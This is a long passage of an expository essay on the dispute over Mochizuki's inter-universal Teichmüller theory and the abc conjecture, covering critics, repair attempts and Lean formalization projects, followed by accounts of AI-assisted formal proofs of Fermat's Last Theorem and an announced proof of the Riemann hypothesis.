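Much of the week's discussion in Kyoto was about whether identical copies need different labels. Mochizuki compares the situation to a line segment. Its two ends look alike, but treating them as the same point turns the segment into a loop. In his view, Scholze and Stix created their loop by treating the two sides of the Theta-link as one. He complains that on the last afternoon they refused to let him use labels at all.

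The mathematician David Roberts took up the question as soon as the documents came out. In an online discussion, he wrote that it is fine to treat isomorphic objects as equal as long as one remembers which isomorphism one is using (Roberts 2018). For example, if one person measures a table in inches and another in centimetres, they can record their results in the same set of real numbers, provided they remember to multiply inches by 2.54 to get centimetres. They go wrong if they convert by the identity, which turns 10 inches into 10 centimetres. Writing "inches" and "centimetres" beside the numbers just helps them avoid this mistake.

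At the time, Roberts thought that Scholze and Stix might have used the identity somewhere they shouldn't have. He later became much more dismissive of Mochizuki's position. In the comments on a 2025 blog post by Peter Woit, *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, he called the use of labels "a complete non-starter" and compared it to worrying that two people must write their names on their copies of the complex numbers in case something goes wrong. He also argued that a sound theory of number fields should not depend on which axioms of set theory one chooses.

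One of Mochizuki's own examples shows what Roberts means. The equation x³ = 2 has a real solution, ∛2, and a complex solution, ω∛2, where ω is a cube root of 1 other than 1 itself. Adding either solution to the rational numbers produces a field, and the two fields are isomorphic. Inside a larger field containing both, they share only the rational numbers. Mochizuki points out that if we drop the labels and treat the fields as one, we get a contradiction, such as ∛2 = ω∛2, which would make ω equal to 1.

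That is correct, but the two fields are distinguished by how they sit inside the larger field, not by their labels. We can use a single abstract field for both without contradiction if we write down both maps into the larger field, one sending x to ∛2 and the other sending x to ω∛2. These maps contain all the information that the labels were meant to preserve.

Roberts's point means that "you removed the labels" is not yet a mathematical objection to Scholze and Stix's diagram, though they may still have written down a wrong map. Mochizuki would have to say which of the diagram's maps is wrong or does not belong in the proof. He partly does this by rejecting the step that equates the ordinary real numbers on the two sides. But he still has to specify the maps from each pilot into the common container, which labels cannot supply, and show that these maps give the q-pilot a log-volume no greater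 than that of the enlarged region, which labels cannot show either.

### Boyd's account

James Douglas Boyd, who runs a science-writing project called SciSci Research, interviewed Mochizuki at length and was in contact with him from 2023 to 2025. In September 2025 Boyd published an account that sided with Scholze and Stix. He argued that IUT's set-up contains contradictions and that Mochizuki keeps them from appearing by labeling the data on each side of a link differently. In a comment on Woit's post, Boyd compared this to a computer program with a syntax error. No error appears when the left and right sides of the faulty statement run on separate computers, but one does when both run on the same computer. *The Problem With Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory* makes a similar comparison, to a software command that displays "2 + 2 = 5" without evaluating it.

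In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (October 2025), Mochizuki calls Boyd's article "a highly irresponsible piece of amateur journalism" and the episode a betrayal. He says Boyd had repeatedly told him in private that the main claims of Scholze and Stix were obviously absurd.

Mochizuki's mathematical answer is that "there is no contradiction in the set-up". If there were, he argues, the grid of Hodge theatres could not exist, and he says he has never seen a professional mathematician claim that, including Scholze and Stix. He describes his labels as ordinary bookkeeping: they are pairs of whole numbers that mark each Hodge theatre's position in the grid. He argues that any theory breaks down if people are free to remove such distinctions. For example, treating 2 and 3 as the same number turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 1 + 3 = 3, but this doesn't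 reveal a flaw in addition.

Mochizuki has the better argument on whether the set-up is contradictory. His toy model matched 2 with 8 without claiming that they are equal. Boyd's comparison to a syntax error would be fair only if the Theta-link were a false equation, but it is a claim that a certain map exists. One of Woit's readers complained that Boyd's article made the dispute sound like a question about the philosophy of mathematics when it was about whether a proof was correct and complete. Boyd wrote in the same discussion that he had nothing firmer to say about abc than Scholze and Stix did.

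But a set-up can be free of contradictions and still not imply what its author wants. The example with 2 and 3 shows that some identifications destroy a structure, which nobody doubts, but not that the ones Scholze and Stix made do so.

### Who has to prove what

In the same report, Mochizuki writes that it "remains a complete mystery" why anyone believes that the simplified version has a logical connection to his theory. He puts the burden of proof on those who proposed the simplification, and says that Scholze and Stix have not answered his invitations to discuss it further. Fesenko likewise holds that they refuted only their own oversimplified version. (Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, rejects both Mochizuki's proof and the Scholze–Stix argument.)

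Mochizuki is right that a failure of the simplified version does not by itself prove that the original fails. To show that no derivation of Corollary 3.12 can succeed, Scholze and Stix would need a further argument, which their manuscript does not contain. But withholding belief doesn't require showing that much. If capable readers ask how the inequality follows from Theorem 3.11, it isn't enough to tell them they have misunderstood the theorem.

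Some of the disagreement has no mathematical answer. Mathematicians can speak of one object used twice or of two isomorphic copies, and can choose one map or keep a whole set of them. The truth of an inequality cannot depend on these choices, or on whether the simplified theory still deserves the name IUT, provided that everyone states the maps they are using. Mochizuki lists part of the opposition to his labels and sets of maps as a matter of taste.

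The question of whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11 has an answer. A supporter could define the container, the maps into it and the volumes, and then derive the inequality without relying on a reader's interpretation. A critic could look for a structure that satisfies everything Theorem 3.11 states but violates the inequality. Finding one would prove that the corollary needs something beyond the theorem. The 2018 exchange produced neither such a derivation nor such a structure.

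Boyd doubted that a proof assistant such as Lean would help, because each side could write code for its own version, one keeping the copies apart and the other merging them. Mochizuki called this absurd. Timothy Chow, another mathematician who commented on Woit's post, also thought that such choices would become irrelevant if somebody turned Mochizuki's argument into a formal proof of abc. (A formal proof by some other route would show that abc is true, but not that Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11.)

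Chow was less hopeful about what would happen if the argument had a gap, because Mochizuki could always say that the people trying to formalize it were incompetent or the software was inadequate. A proof assistant can confirm a proof, and it could in principle confirm a disproof of abc, but it cannot show that someone who claims to have a proof doesn't have one.

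## Publication, repair attempts and formal checking, 2020 to 2026

The dispute over Corollary 3.12 made no progress while Mochizuki's papers went through peer review. The journal *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (PRIMS) accepted all four in April 2020, more than seven years after he had put them online, and published them together in 2021, on pages 3 to 723 of a double issue.

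Mochizuki was editor-in-chief of PRIMS, his own institute's journal, so a separate committee led by his Kyoto colleagues Masaki Kashiwara and Akio Tamagawa handled the papers without him. Journals often make similar arrangements when an editor submits work. People from his own institute still made the decision, although the best-known objection came from outside it.

### Reactions to the published proof

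Publication did not give IUT the usual standing of refereed work, which mathematicians normally feel free to cite without reading the proofs. In 2021 Scholze, a Fields medallist, reviewed the four papers for zbMATH Open, a database that mathematicians consult for short reviews of papers. He wrote that the argument for Corollary 3.12, on which the claimed proof of the abc conjecture depends, was not a proof.

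Woit wrote in *ABC is Still a Conjecture* that mathematicians had "lost interest and moved on" since 2018, and that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham still believed in the proof. In October 2025, by contrast, Mochizuki wrote that IUT consisted of five papers in two refereed journals and that mathematicians had verified it "countless times". He also defended writing for the anabelian geometers around his institute, since most research papers address a narrow circle of experts. They do, but experts in neighbouring fields can usually find someone outside that circle who has read the paper and will vouch for it.

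DL, a commenter on *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, reports having pointed out eight to ten mistaken proofs of interesting results over ten years. Typically, the author spent a couple of days thinking DL had misunderstood, then agreed that there was a gap, tried for a couple of months to fill it, and withdrew the claim. DL concluded that after ten years IUT deserved no more patience. The comparison shows how unusual the IUT dispute is, though an author who refuses to withdraw a claim can also be right.

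The fifth paper is *Explicit estimates in inter-universal Teichmüller theory* (2022), which Mochizuki wrote with Fesenko, Hoshi, Arata Minamide and Wojciech Porowski for the *Kodai Mathematical Journal*. In the original papers, Mochizuki said that the constant K in the abc inequality exists but gave no value for it. The new paper adapts the theory so that it also works at the prime 2, and replaces the unknown constants with numbers. From these the five mathematicians deduce Fermat's Last Theorem for all prime exponents above about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, using other people's results to cover the smaller ones.

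Explicit numbers make a theory easier to test, because a single triple could contradict them. Dimitrov had found the error in the fourth paper by a similar test. But the new constants are so large that no triple anyone has written down can test the inequality. The paper also relies on the same derivation of Corollary 3.12, so it cannot support that derivation.

In July 2023 Nobuo Kawakami, the founder of the Japanese media company Dwango, offered a million dollars to the first person to publish a paper showing a fatal flaw in IUT. He also funded smaller prizes for work that developed the theory. The first, in 2024, went to the paper on explicit estimates.

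If nobody collects the million dollars, that will be weak evidence that the proof is sound. The offer suits a critic who can point to a false statement, but Scholze and Stix mainly complained that they could find no argument at the decisive step, and it is hard to turn that complaint into a theorem that a journal would print. Woit also wrote in 2026 that he had stopped asking specialists about the proof because they had long been telling him it was a waste of time.

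### Joshi's theory

Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona thinks both sides are wrong. In his 2025 report, he writes that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete, that "every assertion" of Scholze and Stix is false, and that his own papers supply what is missing. He concludes that his work and Mochizuki's together prove the abc conjecture.

Joshi's criticism of Mochizuki concerns IUT's *arithmetic holomorphic structures*. Each is, roughly, one version of a number system with its own addition and multiplication, like the two copies of a ring in the toy model. The proof compares and averages quantities from many such structures. Joshi objects that Mochizuki declares them to be distinct without giving a way to show that two of them differ. He thinks this leaves even Theorem 3.11 unproved, a harsher verdict than that of Scholze and Stix, who thought the theorem was trivial. He believes Scholze and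 Stix noticed the same weakness and wrongly inferred that different structures cannot exist.

Joshi looks for the different structures among fields that contain the p-adic numbers. One can enlarge the p-adic numbers until every polynomial equation has a solution and every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another converges. Other fields of this kind exist besides the smallest, and Joshi points out that mathematicians have known since the 1930s that p-adic arithmetic has inequivalent versions.

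To relate these fields, he uses *tilting*, an operation from Scholze's own theory of perfectoid spaces. It works with sequences that consist of a number, a p-th root of it, a p-th root of that root, and so on forever. Multiplying two such sequences term by term gives another sequence of the same kind. Adding them term by term generally does not because, as in the toy model, taking powers does not preserve addition. Tilting replaces the term-by-term sum with a limit that does give a sequence of the same kind, and this turns the sequences into a new field in which p equals 0.

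Different fields can have the same tilt, and are called its *untilts*. They share the multiplication of these sequences but can differ in their addition, which is the kind of difference IUT needs. If Joshi is right, the two sides of a Theta-link differ because they use different fields. Roberts had complained that Mochizuki's labels carried no mathematical content, and this would give them some.

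Joshi also goes through the Scholze–Stix manuscript section by section and cites one of his own results against each claim. Their main argument concerns a loop that multiplies a size by j². He replies that his version of the Theta-link exists and does scale by j².

Even if all these structures exist, that alone does not prove the inequality. Scholze and Stix asked how to compare two sizes on a single scale without losing the factor j² or allowing an error large enough to outweigh it. Having two different fields makes the question meaningful, but someone still has to make the comparison. Joshi's case therefore depends on the third and fourth papers of his series. He says he makes the comparison and proves Corollary 3.12 in the third, and then proves abc in the fourth.

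Mochizuki rejects Joshi's preprints. Joshi reports that Mochizuki twice denied that the fields at the centre of Joshi's theory have anything to do with IUT. In an October 2025 report, Mochizuki, without naming Joshi, compared the preprints to the "hallucinations" of a chatbot and listed them among the fabricated versions of IUT that he says have no logical connection to the original. He added that their author had published no refereed paper in either of the two relevant research areas. That is a poor argument, and an odd one from Mochizuki, who complains in the same report that people believe Scholze and Stix because they are "top mathematicians".

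According to Woit, Scholze also disagrees with Joshi. A reader of *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* quotes a 2020 comment in which Scholze wrote that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". Joshi presents IUT as a special case of his own theory, so Scholze would understandably not expect the repair to succeed.

Woit wrote in autumn 2025 that every expert he had asked was pessimistic about Joshi's proof. He saw no point in discussing it further until someone other than Joshi had gone through it, was convinced, and could explain it, and he hoped a reputable journal would find a willing referee. No independent expert had publicly confirmed the proof by then, but the pessimism doesn't refute it, since the pessimists may not have read the papers closely. Joshi is therefore in much the same position as Mochizuki was in 2013, but with less of a reputation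 to draw readers.

### Mochizuki's turn to Lean

In July 2025 Mochizuki attended a workshop on Lean in Tokyo, where he saw a formal version of the standard construction of fundamental groups. It convinced him that IUT could in principle be formalized, though he expected useful results to take several more years. That October he wrote that the main practical obstacle was that nobody had both a thorough understanding of the theory and professional skill in writing Lean. He nonetheless called Lean perhaps the only technology that could free mathematical truth "from the yoke of social/political dynamics".

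Mochizuki did not expect checking in Lean to persuade everyone. He imagined a population that believed Pythagoras's theorem says x²·y² = z². For a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the true version gives 9 + 16 = 25, while the false one would require 9·16 = 144 to equal 25. Lean could prove the true version and refute the false one, but its members could still announce that a computer had disproved Pythagoras's theorem. Mochizuki thinks Scholze and Stix similarly refuted a false version of his theory.

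His April 2026 report describes how the work was going. Mochizuki divides it into five stages:

1. The derivation of Corollary 3.12 from Theorem 3.11.
2. The proof of Theorem 3.11 from the first two IUT papers.
3. The first two papers, taking the earlier work for granted.
4. The earlier work on anabelian geometry, Frobenioids and theta functions.
5. The numerical estimates.

He placed his group early in the first stage. The last two stages have never caused controversy, and he suggests leaving them to other groups or to AI.

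Mochizuki wants a formal proof of IUT mainly to communicate the theory, whereas most people would want one to find out whether it is correct. He considers its logic simple and settled. He describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians refuse to study IUT until they have some confidence in it, but its supporters tell them they can gain confidence only by studying it. A formal record would let readers see the logic without having to trust anyone, and he adds that it would be immune to complaints about his style.

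He began the first stage by splitting the disputed derivation in two with an intermediate statement he calls "Theorem 3.11.5", which does not appear in the original papers. It already includes taking the holomorphic hull, the smallest standard region that contains all the possible outputs. The remaining part compares the two pilots within a single number system. His group has written Lean code for this part, but he describes the code as skeletal and not yet ready for release. Work on the part between Theorem 3.11 and Theorem 3.11.5 was still under way.

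A skeleton of this kind can be valid and still leave the dispute where it was. Mochizuki's own summary of his argument used two positive numbers, A and B, and two facts about them, and its logic takes only a few lines of Lean. (This is an illustration and not his code.)

```lean
theorem height_bound (A B : ℝ)
    (link : -2 * B = -A)
    (algorithm : -2 * B ≤ -2 * A + 1) :
    A ≤ 1 := by
  linarith
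```

The tactic `linarith` derives the conclusion from the two assumptions. Lean accepts the theorem because it states only that A is at most 1 *if* both assumptions hold. The second assumption contains everything that critics doubt, and Lean does not require a proof of it. Nor would Lean require a proof of "Theorem 3.11.5" in a much longer skeleton that took it as an assumption. Such a skeleton could still help, because critics would know exactly which assumption they were being asked to accept.

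Mochizuki reports that the code has already worked as a means of communication with arithmetic geometers who knew Lean well but IUT only superficially. He writes that their discussions were friendly but at first led to the familiar "hopelessness and frustration", which they then overcame by using the code. He does not name these mathematicians or say what they concluded, and until the code is public nobody else can tell how much it assumes.

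### Project LANA

On 31 March 2026 ZEN University, an online university in Japan, revealed that another group had been working on the problem in secret. Preparations for the group's project, LANA ("Lean for ANAbelian geometry"), began in autumn 2023, and the main work began in September 2024. The first aim is to formalize the principal theorems of anabelian geometry and build a library for the subject, and the second is to put IUT into a form that a computer can check.

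ZEN University's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) introduces the project's five core members. Fumiharu Kato, who leads the project, says that the Liquid Tensor Experiment gave him the idea, and he recruited the two people who had led it, Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz. Commelin had told people that he would use Lean on IUT only if Japanese experts in the theory took part. The other two core members are Kiran Kedlaya, whose 2015 lecture at Oxford was the last that most of the audience could follow, and Hoshi, Mochizuki's close colleague. About seven students and younger researchers work with them.

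This was a much better test of the theory than any workshop. The members spent more than a year in intensive discussions and held boot camps in Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States. Hoshi's task was to explain IUT to the others, especially the route from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. Topaz works in anabelian geometry and also writes Lean code. The group was not looking for a reason to reject the proof. Kedlaya had concluded that the inconsistency Scholze and Stix reported came from a miscommunication, and said he would use his "social capital" to promote IUT if the verdict was positive. Commelin and Topaz both thanked Kawakami, who had offered the million-dollar prize, for supporting the project.

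Even so, the team got stuck at one point, which Topaz said they had repeatedly reached from different directions and could now describe precisely enough to formalize. Hoshi wrote with evident regret that many members still felt there was "some insurmountable wall" between the theorem and the corollary, and that he had not fully done his job. Nobody could say whether the obstacle was a gap in the proof or a limit of their own understanding.

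The project published an interim report on 17 July. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) names two things the original papers do not clearly explain. One is why the two calculations of the q-pilot's log-volume are "tautologically equivalent", as Mochizuki says. The other is how to identify one of the algorithm's several possible outputs with the input data.

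In the earlier example with l = 11, the q-pilot has a log-volume of −10. If Mochizuki is wrong on either point, the hull around the algorithm's outputs could have a log-volume of −60, and the corollary would then be false even though neither calculation contained a mistake.

Members of the project also examined the Scholze–Stix manuscript, and a reader named Wolfgang Keller quotes their conclusions in a comment on Woit's blog post *Various and Sundry* (2026). They agree that the conversions in the loop are inconsistent, and that repairing them would need a factor of order l², too large for any proof of abc. But they do not think Mochizuki's argument has to go around that loop. As they understand it, he compares two sizes within the number system on one side of the Theta-link, rather than a volume on the left with one on the right. The inequality then depends on a compatibility condition,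 numbered (9-1) in their report. They write that this condition is "not manifestly false", but they have no proof of it.

Woit read the report as confirmation of what Scholze and Stix had said. He wrote that the project had found a gap in the same place, so PRIMS had published an incomplete proof and its refereeing had failed. Keller objected that the project locates the difficulty differently. Both have a point. Scholze and Stix said that Mochizuki had given no proof of the step from the theorem to the corollary, and LANA's experience strongly supports this, since even Hoshi could not supply one that satisfied his colleagues. Scholze and Stix also said that small modifications could not rescue the strategy, and LANA's analysis does not support that. Whatever happens to the theory, Woit's conclusion about the refereeing is fair in one respect, because a referee should ask for an explanation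 of a step that a team like this cannot follow after a year and a half.

In July the project was still suspending judgement on whether IUT proves abc. It planned to make the open points precise enough to write in Lean, and to keep talking to Mochizuki.

Its other aim does not depend on the outcome. Commelin said in March that foundational parts of anabelian geometry were already going into Mathlib. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, a German magazine article of August 2026, describes mathematicians trying to free the subject from its association with the dispute. Boyd had hoped for the same a year earlier. He wrote that Mochizuki had told him on the record that he was not particularly interested in abc, and that some specialists who don't care about the conjecture find ideas worth using in the IUT papers.

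### What a computer check could settle

Chow pointed out under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that LANA could end the quarrel over abc by producing a formal version of Mochizuki's proof, but that failing to produce one would not show that he has no proof. A formal disproof of abc would refute him, but hardly anyone expects one, especially since Alpöge announced a proof of the conjecture in December 2026. Lean cannot check the claim that a clever enough reader could find the key ideas of a proof in 720 pages of ordinary prose.

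Chow's argument depends on the text being open to interpretation. The four-colour theorem is true, but Heawood showed conclusively that Kempe had not proved it. Kempe had said exactly which colours to swap, so Heawood needed only one map on which the swaps interfered. No supporter of IUT has described the step to Corollary 3.12 in enough detail for anyone to construct a similar counterexample. LANA's compatibility condition may be the closest anyone has come to such a description. Proving the condition would establish the step as the project understands it. If somebody disproved it, Mochizuki could still answer that the project had misread him, though this would be harder to believe because the condition emerged from more than a year of Hoshi's explanations.

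Chow also suggested spending several million dollars on formalizing the proof. Either this would produce a formal proof, or the failure would eventually convince even people outside mathematics that there was no proof to find. The evidence in that case would be people's failure to formalize it, much as a long unsuccessful search suggests there is nothing to find. Chow was pessimistic at first because nobody on Mochizuki's side seemed to want a formal proof. When he learned of the October 2025 report, he called Mochizuki's new enthusiasm a very hopeful sign. That enthusiasm removes one obstacle, since a supporter who has praised Lean as a neutral judge will find it harder to dismiss the software later.

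## Proofs found by AI that nobody can yet explain, 2026

In October 2025 Mochizuki thought the main practical obstacle to formalizing IUT was that nobody knew both the theory and Lean well enough. The following summer, AI removed much of that obstacle for mathematics that specialists already understand. In August 2026 Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Three months later Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with an argument that no specialist already understood.

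### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The proof by Wiles and Taylor was about thirty years old, and Buzzard was already leading a project at Imperial College London to formalize it. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p ≥ 5. The proof uses the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), the type of elliptic curve that links abc to Szpiro's conjecture. In simplest form, the curve has discriminant (abc)²ᵖ/2⁸, so every odd prime in the discriminant's factorization has an exponent that is a multiple of p.

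Wiles showed that such a curve corresponds to a *modular form*, a function with many symmetries. Every modular form has a *level*, a whole number that here equals the curve's conductor. Because of those multiples of p, a theorem of Kenneth Ribet gives another modular form that matches the first modulo p but has level 2. Ribet's theorem requires a condition on the curve, and a theorem of Barry Mazur shows that the curve meets it. No modular form of the required kind has level 2, so a, b and c cannot exist.

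According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem. During the run they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no other mathematics or Lean. A team of Claude agents did the rest on Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Each statement on the platform is a card linked to the cards it depends on. The agents also adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and from an earlier project on a special class of exponents.

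Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true. They also caught mistakes in plans. On the third day, one agent was relying on a claim that the series for certain functions have coefficients with bounded denominators. Another agent pointed out that this was wrong, and the first agent dropped its plan. The counterexample behaves like x/(5 + x) = x/5 − x²/25 + x³/125 − …, whose denominators grow without bound.

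The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem. They finished the part they needed that evening. About five hours later, a human reviewer's remark prompted Claude to reread the finished statements and work out which of Mazur's arguments it had followed. It was one from 1977, not the 1978 argument that Claude thought people usually cite.

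The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. It depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and two independent checkers accepted it. It gave specialists little reason to change their minds about the theorem, but it showed that AI can fill in every detail of a long modern proof that people have already explained. Anyone puzzled by part of the code can go back to the published papers, though, as with Mazur's theorem, the code may take a different route from the one they expect. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes a more serious mismatch. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in a paper that the Lean proof OpenAI published with a result on fluid flow does not match the accompanying written proof.

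### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the *zeta function*, which for s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler had found that this function also equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. Riemann extended it to complex values of s. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. It has infinitely many other zeros, and the first of them above the real axis is at about ½ + 14.13i. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part exactly ½.

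The positions of the zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. The usual estimate for the number of primes up to x is the area under the curve 1/log t between 2 and x. For x = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much larger than √x·log x/(8π), which is about 550 for a million.

Claude had already produced a partial result that specialists could read in the usual way. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* showed that at least two thirds of the non-trivial zeros are on the critical line and are not double zeros. The previous record was 5/12. Hugh Montgomery had obtained two thirds in 1973 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude replaced this assumption with an inequality about matrices, so a reader who knows Montgomery's argument can see which part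 is new.

On 20 November, Alpöge posted the full proof as a four-page note and a Lean archive, without a paper. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026), the archive has 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge decided not to publish. At ten minutes a page, reading it full-time would take about twenty years. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

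### Stepanov's method and theta lifts

Alpöge says the argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced for equations modulo a prime. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1, for example, has 8 solutions modulo 5. A counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis, proved long ago, states that for a typical equation of this kind the number of solutions modulo p differs from p by at most 2√p. For p = 5 this bound is about 4.47, and the difference in this example is 3.

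Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial with a zero of high *multiplicity* at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting a double zero twice, a triple zero three times, and so on. So if the polynomial has degree 1,100 and a zero of multiplicity 10 at each solution, there are at most 110 solutions.

Multiplicity depends on derivatives. The polynomial (x − 1)² has a double zero at 1 because its derivative, 2(x − 1), is also zero there. Whole numbers don't have derivatives, so nobody knew what could take the place of multiplicity in Riemann's original problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which Claude proposed a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn a function with one group of symmetries into a function with another. Each lift imitates some of the effect of multiplicity. For a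 sum over prime powers up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so a sum up to a million needs about a thousand.

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), shows where this fits into the whole. The proof studies the quantity

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y.

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. For y = 10, the sum over 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 is about 9.11, and the other two terms add up to about −7.25, so G(10) is about 1.86. If the hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046·√y of log 2π, which is about 1.84.

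A zero with real part 0.6 would add to G a wave whose height grows like y^0.6. When y is ten billion, y^0.6 is a million, while √y is 100,000. The arithmetic part of the proof, which uses the theta lifts, shows that a combination of such sums stays below a power of y slightly larger than √y on certain stretches from Y to Y^(3/2). These stretches occur for arbitrarily large Y.

Like Stepanov's count, this gives only an upper limit. But a wave that falls must rise again, and the stretches are long enough for it to do so many times. The analytic part of the proof turns this idea into an argument that no zero has a real part above ½. The non-trivial zeros are symmetric about the line, so none can have a real part below ½ either.

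The analytic part is easier to explain, and Lean has checked it separately, taking the upper limit as an assumption. The arithmetic is harder and combines the theta lifts with results from several other advanced areas. Alpöge's outline of it did not help other specialists much. One of them told Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, "It reads like it was written by an insane person," and added that only the Lean proof was a reason to take it seriously. Readers had reacted similarly to Mochizuki's papers, but he had no formal proof.

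### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Eight days before the release, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the day after the release, certified the proof by answering all four.

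The statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it when there was no proof to fit it to. It is short enough to read:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½. The statement would be false if it didn't exclude the negative even numbers, because ζ(−2) = 0. It also excludes 1 because the zeta function is infinite there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

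Alpöge also proved the *generalized* hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe primes that leave a particular remainder, such as 1 after division by 4. For this result, the release supplied its own formal statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains why someone has to read these clause by clause. The sum over odd numbers, 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + …, equals (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s). The first factor is zero at about 9.06i, which has real part 0. The hypothesis would therefore be false if it covered all zeros with real part *at least* 0, so the release correctly limits it to those with real part *greater than* 0.

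Compiling took less than a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on 20 November. Dozens of people repeated the compilation and obtained the same exported proof. For the third question, volunteers wrote a file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that the archive proves exactly that statement.

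Several kernels then checked the proof itself. One of them, nanoda, took less than 28 minutes. Two others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem if set theory is consistent. These proofs also guard against a flaw in Lean's rules, which running more kernels would not reveal. The kernels worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

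A few checks were unfinished when the communities published their statement. Lean's official kernel had accepted every file, but on 22 November it was still checking the exported copy, and Buzzard was waiting for one of the comparison tools to finish. No check had rejected the proof, and Sutherland told a reporter there was "approximately zero" chance of anything fishy.

Volunteers also combined the proof with an earlier formalization to obtain Robin's inequality, which states that for every n above 5,040 the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ·n·log log n. For n = 10,080, the sum is 39,312 and the bound is about 39,877. Robin's inequality is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is, but it does not mention the zeta function, so someone who distrusts Mathlib's definition of that function can read the inequality instead.

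### Making the proof shorter and easier to read

Within two days there was little doubt that the proof was correct, but even Alpöge could not explain it from beginning to end. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it and two other new results by how "digested" they were. The other two, which Alpöge had worked on with other mathematicians and with AI, show that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity in finite time. People could already read a proof for a fluid without friction. The paper on fluids with friction still needed a proper rewrite, but it followed a broadly clear strategy that experts had expected. The strategy is to start from an approximate solution found by computer and show that an exact solution exists close to it.

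Tao ranked the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. His ranking depends largely on whether readers could recognize a plan, as they had with Perelman's use of the Ricci flow, and not on correctness, since all three results have formal proofs. Tao added that the Riemann proof at least had a human author people could ask.

Alpöge can help with the parts he steered, but he has said that Claude is the expert on other parts. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration by mathematicians on the use of AI, told Quanta Magazine that the word "author" covers several roles. An author has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for it and can answer questions. Holmes thinks an AI system cannot fill all these roles. No human can fill them all for this proof either. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical preprints, requires contributors to disclose how much of a text they understand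 and how much of it an AI wrote.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the length of the original and about half the length of the formal proof of the odd-order theorem. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Rubinstein had earlier compiled the original and run it through two kernels, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He and others then tested the shorter proof, and on 26 November six kernels accepted it after five hours.

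The rewriting shows that most of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary. Alpöge had expected a massive simplification, and the first took five days. But the 76,000 lines of compressed code would still fill about 1,500 pages, and a shorter formal proof does not necessarily explain the ideas better.

Rubinstein has also been writing a guide for readers trained in classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 22 November version is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers and two estimates that it proves from known theorems. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright.

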